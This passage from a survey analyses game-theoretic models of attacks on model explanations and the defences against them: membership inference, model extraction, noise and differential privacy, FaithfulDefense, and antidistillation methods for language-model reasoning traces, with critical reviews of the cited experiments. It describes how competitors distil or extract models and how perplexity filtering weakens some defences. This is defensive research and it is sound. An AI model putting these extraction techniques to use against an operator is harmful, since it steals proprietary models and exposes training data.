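| CIFAR-10 | No equilibrium; not above 50% | No equilibrium; below 50% |

The result for CIFAR-100 was also above 50% with the baseline. Kumari and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to large fluctuations in the variance, which kept *L*⁺ and *L*⁻ from meeting.

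The percentages are true-positive rates, the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies as members. Kumari and colleagues calculated them on training records alone, so an attacker who called every record a member would score 100%. The rule classes a record as a member if its variance is below *u*, so a perfect score could simply mean that *u* was higher than every variance in the training data. Most non-members might also have variances below *u*.

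The low scores are also hard to interpret. An attack that found 40% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members would be a serious breach of privacy, but it would look like a failure in these experiments. When Shokri and colleagues included non-members, the variance rule failed on Adult and on photographs. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* tested its attacks at low false-positive rates, where an attacker can be confident about particular people. An experiment on the signalling game would need the same check.

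The attack scores also don't depend on how the game went. Kumari and colleagues assume that both players know the best strategies and thresholds once the game ends, and then apply *u*, the operator's threshold, to the training records. An attacker the operator had blocked early would get the same score as one who had succeeded, so the percentages don't measure whether blocking works.

To test the effect of overfitting, the researchers trained the models on three datasets for 30, 50 and 60 passes through the data. Longer training raised the score on Adult, left it unchanged on Texas and lowered it on Purchase. They conclude that overfitting doesn't necessarily help the attacker. But the threshold may change with the model, so the score on Purchase could have fallen even if members had become easier to distinguish from non-members.

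Kumari and colleagues also created artificial datasets with 10 to 6,000 features. A small network trained to distinguish 100 classes had a loss of about 5.74. If this is the usual logarithmic loss, the network did worse than one that gave every class the same probability, which would have a loss of 4.6. The operator's belief stayed at 1 throughout, so the operator never added noise. A larger network with two classes gave attack scores above 50% with 1,000 features but below 50% with 100 or 6,000. When the larger network had 100 classes, the game had no equilibrium for any number of features, but they still reported attack scores, using a threshold based on the last simulated variance.

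### Repairing the model

It is still useful to model the operator as learning about the user gradually, with each side deciding when to take a step it can't reverse. The stopping equations are standard and work well when the payoffs include fixed costs. Most of the faults are in what Kumari and colleagues put into this framework, and some are easy to correct.

The most important repair is to make it costly to block an honest user. Suppose the operator loses its payoff *s* whenever it does so. If it believes that the user is honest with probability π, blocking yields (1 − π)*k* per unit of variance instead of *s*, so it can be worthwhile only if

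π < 1 − *s*/*k*.

The cut-off for blocking then has the same form as before, with (1 − π)*k* − *s* in place of *k* − *s*. The table uses the earlier invented numbers. For simplicity, it keeps the belief fixed and leaves out the damage an attack would do. Including that damage would make the operator block sooner. The middle column shows the case where the operator takes its belief into account but mistakes still carry no penalty.

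| Belief that the user is honest | Cut-off if mistakes are free | Cut-off if blocking an honest user costs *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 0.2 | 2.04 | 2.72 |
| 0.4 | 2.72 | 8.16 |
| 0.6 | 4.08 | Never block |
| 0.9 | 16.32 | Never block |

The cut-off rises with trust in both columns, the opposite of the published result. With the payoffs from the 2022 preprint, the highest belief at which the operator would still block someone ranges from about 7% for LRP to 50% for Gradient\*Input. The printed belief formula never gives a value below 50%, so the operator would never block anybody before an attack. The payoffs and the belief formula therefore have to be corrected together.

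Correcting the belief formula requires restoring the prior and knowing the attacker's odds of attacking at each point, which depend on when the operator blocks. Gryglewicz and Kolb show how to solve for such odds when one player's behaviour is fixed. The calculation is harder with two active players, but it would provide the *R* that Bayes' rule requires. The attacker's payoff from stopping would also need a new formula, because the one in the 2024 experiments becomes negative when the belief falls below about one third.

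A measure of how much the user has learned would be a better state variable than the variance. The operator has a record of every answer it has given, so it could train a copy of its model on the answers one user has received and see how accurate the copy is. Unlike demand in the pricing game, this measure would depend on the user's queries, which an attacker could choose. For membership inference, the operator could estimate how well the user could now separate members from non-members. If a random process was still needed to keep the mathematics manageable, researchers could fit it to recorded query sequences and test it on held-out ones.

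The operator should also be able to choose the explanation at each stage. It could then move a user it has doubts about from a full attribution to a short list of reasons, which would inconvenience an honest customer less than a block. Without this choice, the game is of little use for deciding how detailed explanations should be.

Finally, the model has only one user, who can't come back after a block. If an attacker can open a new account for $5 and still use everything learned so far, the attacker loses only $5 and the old account's reputation when blocked. An operator that gives clear explanations to new customers would then hardly slow the attack. Making every newcomer earn the operator's trust first would slow it more, but honest newcomers would also have to wait for a useful explanation.

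## Blurring or rewriting explanations to limit what they teach

An operator can also change what its explanations contain by adding noise, choosing the true statements that reveal the least, or rewriting a text so that people can still follow it but a machine learns less from it. In the signalling game in the previous section, the operator added more noise for users it distrusted. Most of the defences below treat every user alike, so honest users are worse off too.

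### Usefulness as a constraint

Let *d* be the operator's way of producing explanations and *a* the attacker's way of learning from them. Write *U*(*d*) for the usefulness of the explanations to honest users and *L*(*a*, *d*) for how much the attacker learns. The operator's problem is

min over *d* with *U*(*d*) ≥ *u*₀ of max over *a* of *L*(*a*, *d*),

where *u*₀ is the lowest usefulness it will accept. Researchers often call this a max-min problem because they write it in terms of the attacker's error, which the operator maximises and the attacker minimises.

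Suppose a lender is considering three kinds of attribution that are all useful enough. A competitor can train a copy of the lender's model directly on the answers, or first repeat each query and average the answers. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of applicants on whom the copy would agree with the lender's model.

| | Train directly | Repeat and average |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 90 | 85 |
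| Fresh noise in every answer | 60 | 84 |
| Rounded numbers | 75 | 70 |

A lender that tests its defences only against direct training will choose noise and expect 60% agreement. The competitor then switches to averaging and gets 84%. Rounding the numbers is the max-min solution, and it limits the competitor to 75%.

Rounding is the lender's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium if the competitor wants to learn as much as possible and the table includes every attack it could use. It isn't part of a Nash equilibrium, because the lender would do better with noise against a competitor that trains directly. If the lender can randomise between noise and rounding, and the competitor must choose its attack without seeing which one was picked, using noise about 17% of the time limits the competitor to 72.4%. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, that mixture is also a Nash strategy.

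If the competitor also cares about other things, such as the cost of queries, its best response may not be the attack that would teach it the most. The max-min solution then still limits what the competitor can learn, but may not be an equilibrium strategy. Replacing the maximum over attacks with one particular attack produces a defence tuned to that attack, with no guarantee against others.

### Noise and differential privacy

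XRand, a defence that Truc Nguyen and colleagues presented in 2023, uses local differential privacy. The operator randomises each explanation before releasing it, so that for any two true explanations *E* and *E*′ and any published explanation *o*,

P(*o* | *E*) ≤ exp(ε) P(*o* | *E*′).

When ε is small, the published explanation reveals little about the true one. With four features, the simplest way to protect the main reason for a refusal is to name the true feature with probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 3) and each of the others with probability 1/(exp(ε) + 3). With ε = 1, the lender names the true feature only 47.5% of the time. With ε = 3, it does so 87% of the time, but the attacker learns much more.

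XRand uses a more elaborate mechanism to hide which features matter most. It is meant to stop attackers from using explanations to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misclassify. According to *SoK*, the 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues, nobody has validated XRand against extraction, membership inference or inversion.

Repetition weakens the guarantee, because the ε of each new answer adds to the total. With ε = 1, an attacker who asks 20 times sees the true feature about 9.5 times on average and each of the others about 3.5 times. The lender can store its first answer and repeat it, but an attacker with several hundred invented applicants can vary their profiles slightly to get new random answers.

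Small changes to an explanation may do almost nothing to stop an attack. One extraction attack in the review trains a copy of the target model on image explanations as well as predictions. When the attack's designers perturbed the explanations slightly, the copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. They tested one simple perturbation against one attack, so the result doesn't show that noise never works. DeepLeak's designers defended against membership inference by clipping and masking explanations and adding calibrated noise to them. This reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

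The operator also has to add noise to everything it releases. The MemGuard defence perturbs a model's confidence scores but not its explanations. Attacks that used the explanations still scored between 0.872 and 0.885, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

Operators can instead train the model with differential privacy. Training then limits the influence of each record and adds noise, so the finished model would probably have been much the same without any one person's data. Anything computed only from such a model, including an explanation, has the same guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the people in the training data. It doesn't stop a competitor from copying the model or protect a new applicant whose details someone reconstructs from her explanation.

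Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, tested whether the noise hinders copying anyway. They added it when training the model, the network that generates counterfactuals, or both. On a dataset of house prices, split at the median into cheap and expensive, an attacker with normal counterfactuals reached 70% agreement with the model after 50 queries and 80% after 1,000. With the most noise in the counterfactual generator, agreement was 50% and 72%.

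With that noise, making the change a counterfactual suggested raised the probability of the desired outcome by only 0.055 on average, compared with 0.488 without it. An honest user therefore lost almost nine-tenths of the benefit. The attacker lost only about a quarter of its advantage over guessing at 1,000 queries, given that guessing yields about 50% agreement on this dataset. Adding noise to both parts gave more protection than adding it to the model alone. At one setting, the attacker's best agreement fell from 75% to about 71%. But noise in the model also makes its decisions less accurate. On recordings of brain activity, the heaviest noise reduced accuracy from 94% to 85%.

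These tests used an attack that was fixed in advance. An attacker who noticed that many counterfactuals didn't change the decision could submit them as queries, find out which were wrong and correct their training data. The protection might then be weaker than the tests indicate.

### Noise computed against a learning attacker

Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, account for the attacker's response. They study a data holder that publishes summary statistics, such as the share of patients with each genetic variant, and an attacker who tries to identify who is in the dataset. One neural network, the generator, takes the true list of members and some random numbers and produces noise to add to the statistics. A second network, representing the attacker, takes the noisy statistics and estimates the probability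 *p*ₖ that each person *k* is a member.

With *b*ₖ equal to 1 for members and 0 for others, the attacker minimises the average of

−Σₖ[*b*ₖ log *p*ₖ + (1 − *b*ₖ) log(1 − *p*ₖ)].

This loss is lowest when every *p*ₖ is the probability given by Bayes' rule. The data holder wants the loss to be high but the statistics to stay accurate. It can either give accuracy a weight in its payoff or limit how much accuracy is lost, which gives the max-min problem above. Two networks that are best responses to each other form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium for players with private information. The attacker can't affect the accuracy of the statistics, so in either version the game is in effect zero-sum. In principle, solving the max-min problem therefore also gives an equilibrium strategy.

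The same measure could be applied to explanations. Suppose half the people an attacker is interested in are past borrowers, and the lender's attributions have low variance for 80% of past borrowers and 20% of the others. Learning whether a person's variance is low leaves the attacker with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether that person is a past borrower, down from 1 bit. If the lender randomly reported the wrong category a quarter of the time, 0.93 bits would remain. Even the best possible attacker would have this much uncertainty, so the lender doesn't need to know how the attacker weighs wrongly identifying someone as a past borrower against missing one.

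Zhang and colleagues tested the method on genetic data, census data and handwritten digits. The learned attacker outperformed the standard statistical attacks. On the genetic data, noise trained against the learned attacker protected against it better than noise tuned to the older attacks did. The lender's table shows the same risk, that a defence can look good until the attacker changes method.

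The guarantee depends on how well the second network approximates the best attacker. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on its error proportional to *w*^(−2/α), where *w* is the network's width and α is the number of dimensions needed to describe the attacker's beliefs. Doubling the width halves the bound if α is 2 but reduces it by only 1.4% if α is 100. Training also alternates between the two networks, which doesn't always lead to an equilibrium.

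Their theorem about repeated releases can't be right as printed. It defines the attacker's remaining uncertainty after several releases as the sum of the uncertainties after each one, plus a further term. Suppose two releases are pure noise, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one person is equally likely to be a member or not. The attacker has 1 bit of uncertainty after either release and still 1 bit after both, but the formula gives 2. Instead of relying on the theorem, an operator that explains many decisions should train the attacking network on all the explanations together, which the method allows.

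### True statements that reveal little

Adding noise to an explanation can make it false. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose FaithfulDefense, a method that uses only true statements. It works for models made of rules, where the lender refuses any applicant who matches at least one rule. An explanation is faithful if it contains every condition of a rule the applicant matched, and it may also include other conditions that are true of her.

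Suppose one of the lender's rules is to refuse people with high utilisation and a missed payment. Stating the rule would reveal the decision for everyone who matches it. The lender could instead say that it refuses people with high utilisation and a missed payment who also rent their home and work part-time, which is true but covers far fewer people. FaithfulDefense searches for the explanation that matches the fewest people in the training data, with a limit on the number of added conditions.

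Finding it is equivalent to the maximum coverage problem, a relative of Set Cover. Each added condition excludes some of the people who match the rule, and the operator wants to exclude as many as possible. Suppose 100 past applicants match the rule, and three more conditions are true of this applicant:

| Added to the explanation | People excluded | People still covered |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two years at her address | 60 | 40 |
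| Renting | 50 | 50 |
| Part-time work | 45 | 55 |
| Address and part-time work | 85 | 15 |
| Renting and part-time work | 95 | 5 |

If the lender may add two conditions, the greedy method first adds the address condition, which excludes the most people, and then part-time work. The best pair is renting and part-time work. The greedy pair excludes 89% as many people as the best pair, well above the guaranteed 63%. But the operator cares about how many people the explanation still covers, and the greedy explanation covers three times as many, so it reveals more. An exact method can find the best conditions, usually in seconds. FaithfulDefense also reuses an earlier explanation whenever one fits, so similar queries often reveal nothing new.

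Zhong and colleagues tested FaithfulDefense on three credit datasets against three attackers, each allowed 2,000 queries. One attacker chose queries at random outside the regions already explained, another used active learning to find informative ones, and the third varied the features that appeared most often in past explanations. The researchers compared three versions of FaithfulDefense with the matched rule alone, the rule with random extra conditions, and LIME.

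On two of the datasets, attackers usually made more mistakes with FaithfulDefense than with the matched rule or random conditions, and sometimes did little better than with no explanations. The advantage was less clear on the third. LIME sometimes gave slightly better protection after about 1,000 queries, because an attacker can build faithful explanations into its copy of the model. But LIME's explanations were less accurate. Used as rules, they would have refused between 3% and 20% of the applicants the model approved, while the other methods' explanations would have refused none.

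In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) also try to reveal less near the boundary, but by changing decisions. They study services, such as video recommenders, that predict the value of each option from a user's features and then choose the best combination within some limits. An attacker sees only the choices. For many such problems, these are enough to recover a linear prediction model up to scale, and queries close to a tie between two choices are the most informative.

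The defence acts only when two options are nearly tied. If the service predicts a value of 1.00 for one video and 0.99 for another, it picks one at random, so it loses at most 0.01. It stores the result and makes the same pick whenever those two are nearly tied, so an attacker can't remove the randomness by averaging repeated answers. If "nearly" means within an angle ε, the average loss is at most ε times the average size of the prediction times the greatest distance between two possible decisions.

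Elmachtoub and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of an attacker who fits all the altered answers as if they were optimal. The bound comes only from cases near a tie and can't exceed ε. In one experiment ε was 0.0015, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. Attackers made larger errors with the defence than without it, even after 3,000 queries, and they usually did best with a mixture of near-tie and random queries.

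This defence protects the exact model better than it protects the business. Storing an answer for each tie in effect moves the border between two options by a small fixed amount. An attacker who learns the moved border has a copy that makes the same nearly optimal choices as the service. Elmachtoub and colleagues describe the operator as a Stackelberg leader, but they do not model attackers who take the defence into account, which they leave to future work.

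### The reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This reasoning trace helps users check the answer, but a competitor can also train a smaller model on it. Researchers call this process distillation, and they call the smaller model the student and the original model the teacher. Some companies show only a summary of the trace. Antidistillation methods aim to show more than a summary while making the text less useful for training a student.

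Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, formulate this as a max-min problem:

max over *D* in *B* of min over *A* in *F* of E[loss of the student *A*(*D*)].

Here *D* is the set of traces the operator releases and *A* is the student's training method. *F* contains every method the competitor might use, including any data cleaning. *B* contains the sets of traces that are hard to distinguish from normal ones. Without the restriction to *B*, the operator could release nonsense. The student would learn nothing from it, but readers would find it useless and a competitor could easily filter it out.

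Their own method, TARS, doesn't solve this problem. It uses the teacher's attention patterns to find sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace, then deletes up to a set number of them, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy does too. Students learned less as TARS deleted more, but TARS never calculates how a student would respond. Allouah and colleagues (2026), cited by Hartman and colleagues, do model a student that adapts.

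Deleting sentences makes the traces worse to read. On a set of competition mathematics problems, another language model rated the original traces 4.62 for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.34 with up to five deletions and 2.56 with up to 30. On easier school problems, it fell from 4.89 to 3.12 with ten. The deletions were also fairly easy to detect by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Five deletions raised perplexity by 24% on the competition problems. An older method, Antidistillation Sampling, raised perplexity by at most 7%, but it reduced the teacher's accuracy and filled many traces with repetition.

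Rewriting can preserve more of the content. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, remove remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and put each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. The remarks carry little information for readers, but students rarely predict them, and training on a word changes a student more when the student gave that word a low probability. If the student is choosing between two words and gives the right one a probability of *p*, the squared size of the correction is 2(1 − *p*)². That is 0.02 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.62 when *p* is 0.1. Putting conclusions first is common in mathematics and doesn't bother people, but a student trained on such traces has to produce each conclusion before generating the steps that lead to it.

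The table gives students' average scores on four tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Size of student (parameters) | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| 7 billion | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| 32 billion | 69.8 | 63.7 |

These students trained on about 17,000 traces. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 43.6 when trained on 114,000 rewritten traces, still below its score with 17,000 originals. Ding and colleagues don't report what the students scored before any distillation, so readers can't tell from the table what share of the benefit the rewriting removed. They also collected 31 questionnaires, in which most respondents judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries.

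A competitor could ask another language model to move the conclusions back and restore the remarks, though Ding and colleagues didn't test this. They found that simply counting such remarks identifies 88% of rewritten traces with a 1% false-alarm rate. They consider this an advantage because it could help an operator recognise a model trained on its traces. Hartman and colleagues consider detectable changes a weakness because they show the competitor what to repair.

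Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, instead train a small add-on that changes the teacher's probabilities for each next word. During training, they use a stand-in for the student to find where imitation is most fragile, and the add-on shifts probability there towards other plausible words. Other parts of the training keep the teacher accurate and fluent. The method, CALA, increased the time to generate a batch of answers by 22%, while Antidistillation Sampling more than tripled it.

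Dao and colleagues also tested a competitor that discards the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity before training. The table shows the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems. Each result comes from a single run, and the two defences are matched for the teacher's accuracy.

| Teacher's accuracy | CALA, all traces | CALA, filtered | Antidistillation Sampling, all traces | Antidistillation Sampling, filtered |
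|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| About 84% | 50.8 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| About 79% | 47.3 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| About 65% | 34.2 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

If the competitor never filters, CALA is better at every level. But a competitor can train one student with filtering and one without, then keep the better one, so the higher number in each pair is the one to compare. By that measure, CALA is better by 4.6 and 2.7 points in the first two rows and worse by 1.4 and 3.3 in the last two. This comparison covers only two attacks, and Dao and colleagues note that they haven't tested competitors that paraphrase the traces or check them for errors.

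### Whether a distorted explanation is still an explanation

A natural objection to all these methods is that a distorted explanation no longer tells someone why a decision was made, which is its purpose. Leaving things out is still defensible, because every explanation in the lender's original table except the published model omits something, and US rules require only the principal reasons. Rounded numbers and rewritten traces that keep all the steps are defensible on the same grounds.

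It is much stronger against false statements. A lender that names the wrong main reason more than half the time is misinforming people, whatever its privacy guarantee. Someone may work for months toward a counterfactual that doesn't change the decision. The operator can at least check each counterfactual before sending it, and move it further from the boundary until it changes the decision. The applicant would then have to do more than necessary, but she would get the loan. This might not hinder the attacker much, because the simpler attacks that Khouna and colleagues ran usually did better with approximate counterfactuals.

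FaithfulDefense is a harder case. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could split its rule in two, one for renters who work part-time and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. The longer explanation would then state an actual rule of the model. But an applicant told she was refused for high utilisation, a missed payment, renting and part-time work may look for full-time work, and the lender would still refuse her if she found it. Zhong and colleagues say their explanations can help people improve their situation, which is doubtful when half the conditions make no difference. The explanations may also create a legal problem, because the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

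The usefulness floor is supposed to prevent this kind of harm, but it can do so only if it measures what people use explanations for. Similarity to the original text and fluency are easy to calculate, but a trace can score well on both and still be wrong. When Dao and colleagues had 50 of CALA's traces checked for valid reasoning, 14 failed, compared with 19 of 50 from Antidistillation Sampling. That difference could easily be due to chance. TARS deletes expressions of doubt first, so a reader may overestimate the model's confidence in its answer.

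Operators could reduce the harm by telling people how they changed the explanations. Differential privacy allows this because its guarantee holds even if everyone knows how the noise works. An applicant who knows that the stated reason is right 87% of the time can take that into account. A method that works only if nobody notices the changes can't be disclosed, because disclosure would also warn the operator's competitors.

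## Which assumptions have been tested

Most of the evidence for these models comes from proofs and simulations. The main exception is a field experiment in Kenya, where researchers told people a decision rule and paid them according to it (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). The table includes that experiment and the main models from earlier sections.

| Model | Adversary | What the operator chooses | What the adversary sees | Solution concept | Strongest evidence |
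|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | Strategic applicant | A decision rule | The whole rule | Stackelberg | Benchmark data (spam reviews) |
| Ghalme and colleagues | Strategic applicant | Whether to publish the rule | The rule, or some past decisions | Best response to the rule or to an estimate of it | Proof; simulation with loan data |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues | Strategic applicant | Whether to publish the algorithm | The algorithm, or nothing | Nash | Proof |
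| Cohen and colleagues | Strategic applicant | A set of possible models to announce | The set | Stackelberg | Proof |
| Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez | Strategic applicant | Counterfactuals, and sometimes the rule too | One counterfactual | Stackelberg | Simulation with credit data |
| Harris and colleagues | Strategic applicant | A policy for recommending actions | The policy and one recommendation | Bayesian persuasion | Simulation with credit data |
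| Björkegren and colleagues | Strategic applicant | A linear rule | The formula, or nothing | Stackelberg | People |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Attacker (evasion) | A defended or undefended model | The choice, or nothing | Nash and Stackelberg | Benchmark data |
| Tan and colleagues | Attacker (fraud) | The odds of using each feature | Not the draw | Mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game | Deployment |
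| Zhang and colleagues | Attacker (membership inference) | Noise in published statistics | The noisy statistics | Bayes-Nash | Benchmark data |
| Kumari and colleagues | Attacker or honest user | When to block the user | Noisy attributions | Markov perfect | Simulation |

Only one of the four models with an attacker, the one by Kumari and colleagues, is about explanations, and it has the weakest evidence.

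### How people respond to a published rule

Models of strategic applicants usually assume that people know how much effort or money each change would take and choose the one with the greatest net benefit. Björkegren and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. They built an app that resembled those of Kenyan digital lenders, which score people on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

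Participants received a new challenge each week. In control weeks the app paid a fixed amount, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. Simple challenges paid a randomly chosen rate for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last weeks of the study, complex challenges offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

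The simple challenges measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In the model, changing a behaviour by Δ costs *c*Δ²/2, and the rule pays β for each unit, so a person chooses Δ to maximise

βΔ − *c*Δ²/2,

which gives Δ = β/*c*. The estimated *c*, in cents, was 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. A reward of one cent each would therefore produce about 29 extra texts, two extra outgoing calls or one extra incoming call.

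The predictions get worse because some people change their behaviour more than others. If everyone changed by the same amount, the operator could subtract it. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so two people with the same income could end up with quite different scores.

Björkegren and colleagues compared a standard rule with a robust one. They fitted the standard rule to people's normal behaviour using LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful features. They chose the robust rule to minimise prediction error after people had responded to it, which makes it a Stackelberg strategy for the operator. The robust rule usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. In the income challenge, for example, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, and the robust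 rule 0.107 cents.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the rules and either kept it secret or published it, showing them the formula and a calculator with sliders for trying out different behaviour. The table shows the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics, across all the complex challenges combined.

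| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, measured | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Published, predicted by the model | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Published, measured | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard rule to a published robust one would raise an operator's error by 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. This is the paper's main estimate of how much transparency increases error. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put this increase at about 8%. Publishing the robust rule raised its error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret.

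The model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the damage from publishing the standard rule. It predicted an error of $7.78, more than twice the $3.66 in control weeks. An operator that relied on this forecast would have feared publishing more than it should, which Cofone and Strandburg think is common.

People needed to be told the rule to game it effectively. When it was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded. When the researchers published it, 75.4% were, although most of these changes were too small or variable to be statistically significant individually.

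In this experiment the price of opacity, measured by the payment error, was negative for both rules (−$0.86 for the standard rule and −$0.42 for the robust one). Ghalme and colleagues mostly found positive values in their simulations. One likely reason is that the Kenyan payments rose smoothly with the score, so a participant who guessed wrongly lost a few cents, whereas in the simulations an applicant who stopped just short of the cut-off got no loan. The Kenyan participants also had no past decisions from which to form a confident but wrong estimate of the rule.

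The 23% may not be typical of other rules. In the study's online appendix (2026), Björkegren and colleagues say they chose prediction targets partly because the two rules differed, which tends to favour targets that are easier to game. The phone data also predicted people's characteristics poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The errors were therefore large before any gaming, and the same absolute increase in error would be a larger percentage for a more accurate rule.

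The incentives to game were also small. Although the income challenge advertised up to 1,000 shillings, the standard rule paid only about six cents for ten extra calls. Someone who wants a loan might try much harder. The experiment compared a secret formula with a fully published one, so it doesn't show what would happen if a lender offered an attribution or a counterfactual. In October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other study that had put such rules into use and measured how people gamed them.

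### Attackers who make mistakes

In most of these games, an attacker who gains slightly more from one action than another always chooses it. Quantal response is a model of people who make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. If action *j* has an average payoff of *U*ⱼ, the player chooses it with probability

P(*j*) = exp(λ*U*ⱼ)/Σₖ exp(λ*U*ₖ).

The parameter λ measures rationality. At λ = 0, the player chooses completely at random. As λ increases, the player becomes more likely to choose the best action.

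The game from the first section shows what this does to an operator's plans. By giving detailed explanations for slightly fewer than one refusal in four, the lender kept a perfectly rational user honest and got almost 2.5. But if the lender gives detailed explanations with probability *p*, a quantal user attacks with probability

1/(1 + exp(λ(1 − 4*p*))).

At *p* = 1/4, this equals 1/2 for every finite λ, and the lender's payoff falls to 0.5. The table shows how well the lender does at *p* = 24% and what the lender should do instead.

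| λ | Payoff at 24% | Best share of detailed explanations | Payoff at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 7.5% | 2.05 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 22% | 2.43 |
| Perfectly rational | 2.48 | Just under 25% | Almost 2.5 |

A lender facing a less rational user has to make attacks clearly unprofitable, not just slightly so. In this game that means explaining less.

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in network security. Their defender places a decoy, called a honeypot, on one machine in a network. The attacker knows the probability that each machine holds the decoy, but not which one does, and picks a machine to attack. The game has the same order of moves as the lender's, though the paper isn't about explanations.

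In the simulated network with 16 machines, the ordinary Stackelberg solution made five machines equally attractive to the attacker. Under the usual assumption that ties are broken in the defender's favour, the defender's payoff was −76.92. Against a quantal attacker, which spread its attacks evenly over the five, the payoff was about −77.4. When Rahman and colleagues used an older system for scoring the severity of software flaws, the tie covered nine machines and the defender's payoff fell much further, from an expected −63.1 to about −80.

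A tiny change to the odds would sway a perfectly rational attacker, but a quantal attacker needs a change large enough to notice, and the size needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ. This is also why moving from 25% to 24% helped the lender a lot when λ was 50 but hardly at all when it was 5.

Rahman and colleagues then optimised the defender's odds against a quantal attacker. In the main 16-machine game, this improved the defender's payoff by 0.03 to 0.49 points, even when the defender had assumed the wrong λ. These gains are less than 1% of the defender's loss. The gains of 46% to 175% in the paper's abstract come from separate tests with rescaled payoffs. The quantal strategy did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the ordinary one against attackers who usually or always picked the best target.

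A less rational attacker can be harder to defend against. In a smaller, eight-machine network, the defender did worst against a moderately irrational attacker (λ = 0.5) and better against both a nearly random attacker and a nearly perfectly rational one. In the lender's game, a random user is the worst, because half of such users attack even when attacking doesn't benefit them.

All the attackers in the study were simulated. According to Rahman and colleagues, earlier researchers had supported quantal response with human-subject experiments on security games, and a patrol-scheduling system called PROTECT had used it in the field. This evidence does not establish whether quantal response describes people who steal models. A thief who runs a published attack without adapting it may make large mistakes, but they would be the same each time, whereas the mistakes in the formula are random.

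### What the operator knows about attackers

The operator also has to know how many users are malicious and what an attack is worth to them. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the best level of detail for an explanation can depend on these two quantities. A lender can give principal reasons, give full attributions or publish its model.

| | Principal reasons | Full attributions | Published model |
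|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's gain from an honest user | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Attacker's cost of copying the model | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Every copy costs the lender 20, however the attacker made it. Malicious users copy the model if a copy is worth more to them than it costs to make, and otherwise do nothing. If one user in ten is malicious, the lender's average payoff per user is:

| Value of a copy to the attacker | Principal reasons | Full attributions | Published model | Best choice |
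|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.15 | Publish |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.15 | Attributions |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.15 | Reasons |
| 10 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.15 | Publish |

As a copy becomes more valuable, the lender at first explains less to keep the attack unprofitable. But once a copy is worth 10, the attacker will make one whatever the lender does. Vague explanations then only hurt honest users, so the lender might as well publish.

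The share of malicious users matters just as much. If it were 1% instead of 10%, publishing would be best in every row. When a copy is worth 3, publishing beats giving attributions only if fewer than about 2.4% of users are malicious. The lender's loss from each copy can also change the answer. With 10% of users malicious and a copy worth 3, publishing would be best if that loss were less than 4.5.

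An operator can estimate some of these numbers for strategic applicants. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to incentives for different phone behaviours. The costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations of the published income rule, a robust rule based on these guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement from using the measured costs. The same approach made no real difference for a rule that predicted intelligence.

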